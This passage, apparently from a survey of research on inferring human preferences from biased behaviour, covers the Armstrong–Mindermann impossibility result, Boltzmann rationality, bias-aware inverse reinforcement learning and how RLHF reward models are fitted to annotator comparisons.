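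Even brief reflection can raise this problem, as the statistician Leonard Savage illustrated when he described his own reaction to Allais's gambles. He had to choose between gambles 1 and 2, and then between gambles 3 and 4. The table shows their prizes as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
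| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage at first preferred gambles 1 and 4, which broke the axioms he had defended. He then set out the prizes by ticket, as in the table, and saw that tickets 12–100 make no difference to either choice. Both choices depend only on whether he would give up a sure $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he would not, so he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3, and felt that he had corrected an error.

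Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with Savage's reasoning but doubt that it led to the only correct answer. His axioms required him to choose either gambles 1 and 3 or gambles 2 and 4, but gave him no reason to prefer one pair. He could have started from the second choice, where gamble 4 offers a prize five times as large as gamble 3's, with a 10% chance of winning instead of 11%. If he had trusted his preference for gamble 4, he would have switched from gamble 1 to gamble 2. That would also have satisfied the axioms, and he might have felt just as sure that he had corrected an error.

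Reflection sometimes gives a clearer answer. In Tversky and Kahneman's two-gamble problem, it is hard to imagine any reasoning that would return someone to the worse combination once they have added up the amounts.

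## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't learn from behaviour alone both what a person wants and how their biases distort what they do, however much behaviour it observes. An AI system that observed someone for years would have more data than a doctor who has only a few of an unconscious patient's past choices to work from, but it still couldn't separate the person's preferences from their biases using that data alone.

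### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The planner is the procedure, biases included, by which the person turns the reward function into behaviour. The behaviour, π, covers what the person would do in every possible situation:

p(R) = π

The observer has to work out p and R from π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole of π, so watching the person for longer would add nothing.

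Ruth and Carol both turned down a coin toss that would win them $15 or lose them $10. Ruth has a rational planner and a reward function that gives extra weight to losses. Carol has a reward function that counts dollars and a planner that skips the arithmetic. Much stranger people would refuse the bet too:

| Person | Reward for refusing | Reward for accepting | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, dislikes the bet | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest reward |
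| Perfectly anti-rational, likes the bet | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
| Cares about nothing | 0 | 0 | Refuses, whatever the rewards are |

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem holds that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is that for any policy π, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs π. For example, a planner that always refuses an offer will refuse it under any reward function. An observer who makes no assumptions about the planner therefore learns nothing about the reward function from behaviour.

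Researchers already knew that behaviour can fit more than one reward function. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes no choice. Some of it disappears when the observer sees a rational person act in several environments. Observing more environments doesn't remove the ambiguity between planner and reward function, because π already describes the person's behaviour in every environment.

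To show how costly a mistake could be, Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. The regret of a policy is the difference between the reward it earns and the most that any policy could have earned. If σ is the policy an AI follows on the person's behalf, and σ′ is any policy it could have followed, then:

max over R of Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ × max over σ′ and R of Reg(σ′, R)

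Suppose the AI has to accept or refuse the bet for someone, and each action has a reward between −1 and 1. The worst mistake is to pick an action worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which gives a regret of 2. If the AI decides by tossing a coin, its expected regret is at most 1. If it favours either action, some reward function makes its expected regret more than 1. The AI therefore can't guarantee an expected regret below half the maximum.

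The bound is a worst case over every possible reward function, including those of people who want the opposite of everything they pursue. It doesn't imply that such people are likely, so an observer might hope to exclude them on general grounds.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this principle excludes the anti-rational person, which looks like a needlessly complicated explanation. They used a standard measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question.

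Suppose the simplest planner and reward function that fit a person's behaviour take a program of 1,000,000 bits. Adding an instruction of perhaps 100 bits to apply the planner to the reward function gives a program that outputs the behaviour. Another 100 bits or so turn that program into a planner that always produces the behaviour, paired with a reward function that is zero everywhere. This degenerate pair fits the behaviour but explains nothing, and it needs at most about 1,000,200 bits. Armstrong and Mindermann construct a second degenerate pair, in which the reward is 1 for doing what the person would do and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Such degenerate pairs are all nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits the behaviour.

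Reversing an explanation costs even less. Define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as if its signs were switched, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Applying it to the reversed reward function gives:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Someone who wants to be healthy and plans fairly well behaves exactly like someone who wants to be ill but whose planning works against that goal to the same degree. The two descriptions differ only in the signs of the goal and the planning, but an AI that adopted the second would try to make the person ill.

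Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann found that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the standard degenerate pairs, but an observer could still use one degenerate pair for half of all situations and another for the rest.

The argument is only semi-formal, partly because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single digit 0 stands for the person's true planner and reward function, and the true explanation would then be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as switching a sign or finding the largest number take only a few symbols. There is no agreed definition of "reasonable", but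 this seems a minor gap, because inventing a language that favours the true explanation requires already knowing that explanation.

A more serious gap in the argument is that an explanation can be almost as simple as the simplest one and still be far less probable. A common formal version of Occam's razor halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit of length. If the true pair were even 100 bits shorter than the degenerate ones, this rule would overwhelmingly favour the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore also requires the pair that people would find reasonable to be more complex than the degenerate ones, which they only conjecture.

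Their main reason is that a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of information about biases. For example, it must specify how much an arbitrary number shifts what this particular person will pay for wine and, separately, for chocolates. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, as Slovic and Tversky's students did about Allais's problem, so a reasonable pair has to include somebody's answer to that question.

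This shows that a reasonable pair is complex, but so is the behaviour. If the brain does work by combining desires with shortcuts, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might describe those desires and shortcuts. The conjecture could then be false, and favouring simpler explanations would rule out the one in which the person cares about nothing. It still wouldn't reliably rule out the reversed explanation, which is within a few symbols of the original's length. Which of the two is shorter could depend on whether the programming language has a shorter command for "largest" or for "smallest".

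### Looking inside the person

An observer who could see how a person reaches decisions would have more evidence of their preferences than behaviour alone provides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, but Alice calls his bet. She may want money and have calculated that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and both explain the call.

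If Alice were a computer program, the observer could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this helps only if a variable called "probability of winning" really represents that probability. Brains have no labelled variables, so the observer would need further assumptions to interpret what they found in her brain.

Sometimes even knowing exactly how an agent works does not settle what it prefers. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017) describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses a second button. The switch could be forcing the machine to act against its preference for the first button, freeing it to press the second button it had preferred all along, or changing which button it prefers. The machine's full program is known and fits all three descriptions.

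### When the observer knows how people plan

Economists and AI researchers usually avoid these problems by assuming a planner, typically one that is rational apart from random errors. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that this assumption isn't enough to recover a person's preferences and beliefs together. Even if the beliefs are known, setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it always fits the behaviour perfectly. This reward function only restates the behaviour, and it may give wrong predictions if circumstances change.

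Researchers therefore add more assumptions. A common one is rational expectations, which holds that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky's work on judgement gives good reason to doubt it. When researchers can safely assume what someone wants, they can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study that assumed professional tennis players want to win the game when they serve, and used this to infer how they thought the direction of a serve would affect their chances.

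Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Observation to Intervention* that a bias can stay hidden even when the observer knows how a user learns and chooses. In their model, the user repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which succeeds at its own unknown rate. The user starts with beliefs about these rates and updates them by Bayes' rule. In each round, the user draws a plausible rate for each option from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. The observer sees which options the user picks, but not whether those picks succeed.

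A biased user sometimes misperceives the outcome. They see a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. These probabilities never change, so Biechy and colleagues call this a static bias. If an option's true success rate is μ, the rate the user perceives is:

ν = u × μ + v × (1 − μ)

Suppose two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, and the user has a u of 0.9 and a v of 0.2:

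First option: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

Second option: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.48

Now take an unbiased user whose options actually succeed 76% and 48% of the time. If both users start with the same beliefs, they are equally likely to make any given first choice. For each option, both users have the same chance of seeing a success, so they update their beliefs in the same way and are equally likely to make any given second choice. The same reasoning applies to every later round, so the biased user produces each possible sequence of choices with the same probability as the unbiased one.

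No analysis of those choices can tell the two users apart better than guessing. In simulations of up to 800 rounds, Biechy and colleagues' classifiers were correct about 50% of the time, as the theorem predicts.

The distortion in this example is fairly harmless, because the first option still looks better. A static bias multiplies the gap between two options by u − v, which here reduces it from 0.40 to 0.28, and it preserves their order as long as u is larger than v. If u were 0.3 and v were 0.8, the first option would seem to succeed 40% of the time and the second 60%, and the user would come to favour the worse one. An observer who assumed the user was unbiased would then conclude that the worse option served them better. But someone who perceives most failures as successes and most successes as failures must be rare.

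The theorem also depends on the observer not seeing the outcomes of the user's choices. In the simulations, an observer who did see them could learn which kind of user it was watching. Biechy and colleagues argue that an AI usually can't see the true outcomes, and that relying on the user's own reports could reinforce the bias. This is plausible for advice about relationships or careers, but less so when the outcome is whether a program runs or crashes.

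### Exposing a bias by intervening

Some biases become visible if the AI changes what happens to the user. Biechy and colleagues examined a form of confirmation bias in which the user recognises every success but may mistake a failure for a success, more often the more confident they are in the option. Such a user can get permanently stuck on an inferior option. In one simulation of 1,000 rounds, the biased user lost 17 times as much through poor choices as an unbiased one.

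To test for this bias, the AI makes an option fail many times in a row. Suppose a user starts with the beliefs of someone who has seen the option succeed five times and fail once, so they expect it to succeed 5/6 of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user's estimate falls to 5/22, or about 23%, and they will probably have lost interest in it. A user who perceives all 16 failures as successes raises their estimate to 21/22, or about 95%, and keeps choosing the option.

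In simulations that started from these beliefs, it took 16 rounds to tell the two kinds of user apart about 95% of the time when the AI also dictated which option they took, and 27 rounds when users chose freely. Biechy and colleagues could guarantee similar accuracy only after 260 rounds, and only for a user who is already confident in the option and almost never notices its failures.

The same test can miss a static bias. If v is 0, the user never mistakes a failure for a success, so they see a forced failure as an unbiased user would, and the test can't tell the two apart. In the example where v is 0.2, the biased user would see a fifth of the forced failures as successes and would eventually behave differently. Biechy and colleagues don't work out how long this would take, and they leave open which interventions would best identify such a user. They also don't know whether passive observation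 could reveal confirmation bias, since their impossibility theorem covers only static biases.

Biechy and colleagues have not tested the method on people, whose biases may vary from day to day and who may stick with a failing option out of habit or because their goals have changed. They admit that 16 failures in a row would drive many real users away, and they think that AI systems should never fabricate outcomes. They suggest using real evidence against the user's belief in low-stakes settings, with the user's consent. Even a successful test would only show that the user is biased, and the AI would still have to decide what to do about it.

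### How people read each other

Yet people work out each other's preferences every day. A colleague who sees Carol refuse the bet and then groan when someone explains it will conclude that she wanted the money, and most other observers would agree.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. Their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people who agree about each other's preferences must share assumptions that they didn't derive from observed behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They might concern which reward functions are likely or what counts as approximately rational behaviour. If people share these assumptions, developers could supply them to an AI.

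*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which developers label a few examples, such as a case of anchoring as a bias, and tell the system that people are at least weakly rational. The system can then make sense of what people have written about preferences in psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels. Without the labels and the assumption about rationality, that writing is just more behaviour to predict. For example, a system that treated everyone as perfectly rational could explain a person's confession of a mistake as words chosen to serve some goal.

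In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a system to separate them using a few labelled examples. Armstrong thinks anchoring is formally very close to a taste. Someone who pays more for wine after seeing a high number could be making an error, or could enjoy wine more on such occasions. The system might learn categories that match the labelled examples and then go wrong on new cases. Greater intelligence wouldn't help if the categories were poorly defined. Copying the human ability to read other people wouldn't help either, unless the system could first identify that ability among everything else the brain does.

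In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. People who watch television all evening may approve of a plan to exercise instead. If their preferences are the same in both cases, a bias must be affecting the action or the approval. This could reduce how many examples developers have to label, but they would still have to decide whether the action or the approval was closer to what the person wanted.

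### How much an observer has to assume

An observer can easily exclude the strangest explanations by assuming that people want something and are better at getting it than someone who acts at random. Hardly anyone would object to this assumption, and it rules out both the person who cares about nothing and the one who plans backwards.

Ruth and Carol are both reasonably good at getting what they want, so their competence doesn't separate them. If someone explained the bet to them, Carol would accept it and Ruth would still refuse. But π covers every situation, so it already includes how each would respond to the explanation. π also fits the theory that Carol dislikes bets until someone explains them and likes them afterwards. To conclude that she wanted the money all along, the observer has to assume that her informed choice counts for more than her uninformed one. Bernheim and Rangel assumed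 much the same when they excluded the choices of a patient who had misread a leaflet.

Most people would accept that assumption for Carol, but they agree less about someone who knowingly breaks the independence rule. Observers with different views of rationality will reach different conclusions about that person's preferences, however much behaviour they observe.

This does not imply that people lack preferences. Even if Ruth knows exactly what she wants, the theorem applies to anyone who tries to infer it from her behaviour alone.

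The assumptions also have to be accurate. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied the effect of small errors in an observer's model of the planner. Boltzmann rationality, for example, is the assumption that people choose better options more often, with one parameter, β, governing their random mistakes. A wrong β is harmless because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. But a tiny error in how much the person is assumed to discount the future can produce a reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

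Suppose a woman values a reward next year at 0.99 times the same reward today, so she is indifferent between 990 units now and 1,000 units next year. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.98 thinks the later reward is worth only 980 to her, and concludes that waiting gives her a hidden benefit worth 10 units. If the observer is trying to measure preferences worth only one or two units to her, this error is larger than the preferences themselves.

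Skalse and Abate's result describes the worst case, because it allows almost any reward function to be the true one. Observers can get better guarantees by considering only a limited set of plausible reward functions, as long as the true one is among them.

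## Learning preferences with a model of human bias

An algorithm cannot separate a person's preferences from their biases using behaviour alone, so to infer a reward function it has to start with a model of how the person plans. The usual model allows only for random mistakes. Since 2016, researchers have tried adding systematic biases to it, including some that Kahneman and Tversky described.

### Boltzmann rationality

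Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person picks option a is:

P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(b))

U(a) is how much the person values option a, and the sum covers every option b on offer. With only two options, a and b, the formula becomes:

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (U(a) − U(b))))

The parameter β, which is zero or more, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows, they get closer to always picking the better option. When β is 1, a person picks an option that is better by 1 unit about 73% of the time, and one that is better by 3 units about 95% of the time. An algorithm infers preferences by searching for the values of U that make the observed choices most probable.

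Rawat and Rust point out that economists use the same formula, which they call the logit model, but interpret its randomness differently. Economists assume that people choose perfectly but respond to things the observer can't see, such as an errand that makes the longer road worthwhile. In some AI versions, the randomness is a failure to pick the best option.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a justification for the formula. If an observer knows only that a person settles for results that are good enough on average, the Boltzmann formula gives the choice pattern that fits this description without adding further assumptions. The further the person's results fall short of the best possible, the lower β is.

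The approach works well when people are good at what they are doing. Rawat and Rust report that a model of this kind correctly predicted nearly 80% of taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh. Google Maps applied inverse reinforcement learning to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%.

But the formula always gives the better option a higher probability, so it cannot describe someone who usually gets a choice wrong. It also treats choices as independent, so one mistake doesn't make the same mistake more likely next time. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who wants the shortest walk to work but takes a longer route four days in a row. If the observer already knows what the commuter wants, the formula gives the shortest route the same probability on the fifth day as on the first. An observer who didn't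 know would probably conclude that the commuter likes the longer route.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the formula on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook together. It predicted their moves no better than random guessing. Laidlaw and Dragan then applied the same formula to whole ways of playing instead of separate moves, and updated the probabilities as they watched each player. This version learned players' habits within a game of under three minutes and predicted their moves nearly as well as a model trained on many recordings of other people. Laidlaw and Dragan knew the players' goal in this test and left inferring unknown goals to later work.

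### A hundred small bets

Suppose a woman has a loss-aversion coefficient λ of 2.25 but otherwise values money in proportion to the amount. Someone offers her a coin toss that wins $15 or loses $10. If she gives each outcome its true probability, the bet is worth this much to her:

0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 10 = −$3.75

She refuses it, and she refuses the same bet each time it comes up, although it gains $2.50 on average.

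An algorithm that assumes she cares only about dollars and makes random errors cannot explain this. Accepting is better by $2.50, so the Boltzmann formula never puts the chance of a refusal above 50%. After 100 refusals, the best-fitting β is 0. The algorithm would therefore model her choices as random, although they are perfectly regular.

If the algorithm can also attribute to her a liking or dislike for betting itself, it will infer a dislike. A dislike worth $6.25 reproduces her valuation exactly, since 2.50 − 6.25 = −3.75. But this dislike leads to wrong predictions about other bets. The algorithm would expect her to refuse a coin toss for $10 or nothing, which she would happily take, and to accept one in which she wins $150 or loses $100, which is worth −$37.50 to her.

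Now suppose an assistant handles these bets for her and copies her refusals. Over 100 bets, it gives up an average gain of $250. With k wins, the total result would have been:

15 × k − 10 × (100 − k) = 25 × k − 1,000

The bets lose money overall only if she wins fewer than 40 of them, which happens about 2% of the time. If she cared only about the total, a λ of 2.25 would hardly matter, and the 100 bets would be worth about $249 to her. But if each loss upset her as it happened, the bets would be worth 100 × −$3.75 = −$375, and the assistant would be right to refuse them.

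An algorithm that included λ could predict all her choices, but the assistant would still have to know whether she minds the losses, like Ruth, or wants the money, like Carol.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β from response to response when training language models on human judgements. A low β reduces the weight an algorithm gives to a suspect choice, but doesn't show what the person would have chosen without the bias.

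### Inferring biases and preferences together

One early alternative was to describe a few biases mathematically and infer them at the same time as the preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for time inconsistency, which makes people abandon their own plans. They modelled the inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward worth U after a delay of d is now worth:

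U / (1 + k × d)

The parameter k determines how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 1, and a man is deciding between a donut worth 5 and a meal at a vegetarian café worth 10. The donut shop is three minutes away, and the café is two minutes further along the same road. At the start, the donut is worth 5/4 = 1.25 to him and the meal 10/6 ≈ 1.67, so he sets off for the café. When he reaches the donut shop, the donut is worth 5 and the meal 10/3 ≈ 3.33, so he goes in.

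Evans and colleagues call a person sophisticated if they foresee this change of mind and naive if they don't. A sophisticated person might take a longer route to the café to avoid passing the donut shop. An observer who allowed only for random errors would have to treat both the abandoned plan and the detour as noise.

Evans and colleagues' algorithm considers many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and amount of random error. It uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each one is, given the route taken. If a person heads for the café but stops for a donut, the algorithm infers either a lot of random error or naivety. If the person is naive, the café must be worth more to them than the donut, but not so much more that they would have resisted the donut. The long route also passes a noodle shop. If the shop is closed, the person may have gone that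 way because they wrongly believed it was open.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 50 participants saw someone choose a donut twice and the café once, taking the long route when they went to the café. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. The participants' answers only weakly support the algorithm, because the 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so they may have been evenly split.

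Another experiment gave clearer evidence that people consider temptation. The 120 participants knew that the walker was well informed and had usually gone to the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for choosing the donut, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for taking the detour. Other participants, who lacked this background, more often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences, and the algorithm favoured these explanations too.

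Agreement with human judges is a limited standard, because people may share mistaken ideas about each other's motives. Evans and colleagues acknowledged that the field needed other ways to evaluate such algorithms. Their method also works only for biases that researchers have thought to include.

### Learning the bias from data

Modelling the wrong bias can cause harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take, but an algorithm that attributed the missed deadline to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An assistant acting on this inference could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

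Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. Their planner is a neural network that predicts how a person will move, given a map and the rewards on it. The algorithm learns the planner by keeping the rewards fixed and adjusting the network until its predictions match the person's behaviour. It learns the rewards in the same way, but keeps the network fixed and adjusts the rewards.

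Without further assumptions, the algorithm could match the behaviour using the wrong planner and the wrong rewards. Shah and colleagues assumed that people plan in the same way in similar tasks, and added one of two other assumptions. The first was that the person plans nearly optimally, so they trained the network to plan optimally before fitting it to the person's behaviour. The second was that the person's rewards are already known in some of the tasks, so the algorithm can learn the planner from those.

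They tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator moving around small grids. Six kinds had no random noise. One of these planned optimally, and the other five were impatient in various ways, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows the average share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

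| How the algorithm modelled the planner | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network that starts near optimal and adapts | 87% | 86% |
| Network that learns from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Exact calculation that assumes optimal planning | 96% | 48% |

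Learning the planner gave the best results overall, but when the demonstrators had no noise, it did no better on average than assuming optimal planning. Much of the benefit therefore came from handling noise rather than correcting systematic biases. Without noise, the exact calculation outperformed every network, although five of the six demonstrators were biased. Shah and colleagues concluded that neural networks' imprecision as planners hurt performance more than learning the bias helped. They recommended combining data with what researchers already know about human biases.

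The version without known rewards needed the assumption of near-optimal planning. When Shah and colleagues skipped the initial training, the inferred rewards earned only about 3% of the maximum. The assumption that people plan alike in similar tasks is also strong, since someone may be overconfident about deadlines but cautious on the road. All the demonstrators were simulated, so the results don't show how well the method would work with people.

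### When a bias makes preferences easier to infer

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that people with some biases are often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational person, if the observer knows the bias.

In their main example, a driver has to merge into a lane between two other cars. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges the same way whether or not they care much about speed, so an observer learns nothing about this preference. A short-sighted driver merges if they care little about speed, but leaves the road to overtake the car in front if they care a lot. An observer who knows that the driver is short-sighted can therefore tell from the manoeuvre how much they care about speed.

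Chan and colleagues simulated this with four equally likely sets of preferences. After watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, the observer gave the true set a typical probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. For a driver who planned three steps ahead, the typical probability was about 50%.

In general, an observer learns from behaviour only if people with different preferences would behave differently. The measure of this is mutual information:

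I = H(preferences) − H(preferences | behaviour)

H stands for uncertainty. The first term is the observer's uncertainty before seeing the behaviour, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If every preference leads to the same behaviour, I is zero.

Random errors can be informative for the same reason. A perfectly rational person always picks the better of two options, whether it is slightly or much better. With a β of 1, choosing one option 73% of the time indicates a gap of 1 unit, and choosing it 95% of the time indicates a gap of about 3.

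Chan and colleagues tested eight types of irrationality, including impatience, optimism and an illusion of control, in small simulated problems. With enough data, every type except the one based on prospect theory could, at some strength of the bias, make inference better than it was with a rational person. Modelling loss aversion correctly may therefore fix errors in inference without making the person more informative than a rational one.

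These gains depend on knowing the bias. When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, its inferences were sometimes worse than making none. In one simulated grid, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. An observer who assumes the person can see both will conclude that the nearby reward is worth about as much to them as the distant one.

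A roughly correct model was often enough to do better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. In many cases the observer needed to know the type of bias but not its exact strength. It also helped to model short-sighted people as gradually discounting later rewards, even when they actually ignored everything beyond a certain number of steps. But Chan and colleagues had to test this in simulations, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function.

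### How accurate the model has to be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much small errors in the model of a person distort the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by KL divergence, D, which is zero if the model gives every choice exactly the right probability, and large if the person often makes choices to which the model gives a very low probability.

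Their first result is a discouraging proof that, for any problem in which people choose from a continuous range of actions, a model can be almost perfect by this measure and still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. The proof uses a hypothetical person who behaves as the model predicts except at the exact actions in the data. For example, if an observer saw someone set a dial to 0.4127, that person might be unusually drawn to settings extremely close to that number. This attraction would barely affect the person's overall behaviour, but it would completely change what the observation meant.

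Real people are unlikely to have biases that coincide with the data in this way. Hong and colleagues excluded such cases by assuming that choices respond smoothly to preferences. Roughly, once an increase in the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, a further increase can't make them more likely to choose it. They also assumed that perfect knowledge of the planner would identify a single reward function. The average squared error in the inferred reward then has a limit:

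average squared error ≤ (2 / c) × D

The constant c is larger when the person's choices distinguish more sharply between possible rewards. Better models of people improve the guarantee slowly, because halving D halves the limit on the squared error, which reduces the limit on the error itself by only about 29%.

This seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's finding that a tiny mistake about how much someone discounts the future can ruin the inference. But Hong and colleagues' own formula for such mistakes gives little protection when people are patient. If g is the assumed discount factor, h the true one, n the number of possible actions and R the largest possible reward:

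D ≤ 2 × n × R × |g − h| / ((1 − g) × (1 − h))

The limit on D is 200 when there are two actions, the largest reward is 1, the assumed discount factor is 0.98 and the true one is 0.99. A model with a D that high would be useless, so the formula guarantees almost nothing in this case. Hong and colleagues' experiments also had only one unknown number, whereas Skalse and Abate's worst case covers almost any reward function.

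One of those experiments used ten human participants, who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them, then inferred the pad's position from the policy's behaviour. The model used for this inference at first assumed nearly perfect play, and the researchers gradually mixed the imitation policy into it. As the model came closer to the players' behaviour, the estimate of the pad's position improved, and there was no sign that small errors in the model caused large errors in the estimate.

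This result is encouraging, but the problem was easier than the real one. Hong and colleagues already knew that the players were aiming for the pad, so they could improve the model by mixing in the right answer. Researchers studying what someone wants from a career or a medical treatment don't know the right answer.

### Models since 2025

Recent models of bias are more detailed. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers for whom noticing each object takes effort, so they plan around only some of the objects on the road. Drivers also have habits of attention. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to overlook ice.

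Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice, then tried to explain the driving with standard inverse reinforcement learning, allowing it to add a reward for driving on ice. Even the best-fitting model drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach its destination. It also mostly avoided one of two icy patches, though the original driver had crossed both about equally often. Researchers can use a poor fit like this to detect that they have assumed the wrong planner, provided the reward function isn't flexible enough to fit any behaviour.

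Banerjee and colleagues' own method recovered most of the simulated drivers' habits. In scenes based on real traffic, it needed about 12 minutes of driving to estimate three attentional biases. But the method assumes that the observer already knows what the driver wants, so it estimates biases but not preferences. They also generated the behaviour with the same kind of model they used to interpret it, and have yet to test the method on human drivers.

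People may also choose badly because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before discovering that they enjoy thrillers. A recommendation system that assumed the early choices reflected settled preferences would infer the wrong ones.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that what an observer can learn depends on how this person learns. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss from poor choices eventually shrinks to zero, the observer can find the best genre by copying the latest choice. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of every genre's value, because a person who has settled on thrillers no longer shows whether comedies were a close second or a distant one.

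If the person instead learns the true values but keeps making Boltzmann errors, the observer can recover those values, up to a constant, from how often the person chooses each genre. With a β of 1, someone who picks thrillers three times as often as comedies values thrillers ln 3 ≈ 1.1 units more. The guarantee therefore depends on the person continuing to make mistakes of a known kind.

Other researchers have tried to model the steps of a decision more faithfully. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, studied how people choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Like prospect theory, their model has a stage in which the person simplifies the information and a stage in which they compare the options. For patients x and y, the probability of choosing x is:

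P(x over y) = σ(h(x) − h(y))

The function h scores each of the patient's characteristics and adds up the scores. In one version, σ(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which makes this the Boltzmann formula for two options. The new part is h, which can include shortcuts, such as treating all patients with dependents alike regardless of how many they have, and can let one characteristic change how much another matters. The model assumes that the order of the two patients makes no difference, so it excludes one kind of framing effect.

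Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 55 participants in two earlier studies. The new model correctly predicted 90% of the choices not used in the fitting in both studies. Logistic regression, a standard method that gives each characteristic a fixed weight, correctly predicted 90% and 89%. The new model had a larger advantage, 89% to 85%, on simulated people who used known shortcuts.

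So for real participants, the improvement was mainly in what the model could explain. For one participant, it inferred that a patient's first dependent mattered a lot and a second mattered much less. The years a patient would gain from the transplant counted only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression missed both rules, but its predictions for this participant were nearly as accurate, at 76% compared with 78%.

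Even if the model has found the right rule, the participant may have ignored the exact number of dependents only to save effort. In that case, the participant would want an allocation system to consider that number.

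## Biased judgements in the training of language models

Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model of choice to each person. Developers who use RLHF usually fit one reward model to the answers of many annotators, and they treat any errors in those answers as random.

### From a comparison to a trained model

Before RLHF, developers usually train a language model on examples of good answers. They then typically fit a reward model to annotators' comparisons by assuming that the annotators follow the Boltzmann formula with a β of 1, as Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues explain in *KTO* (2024).

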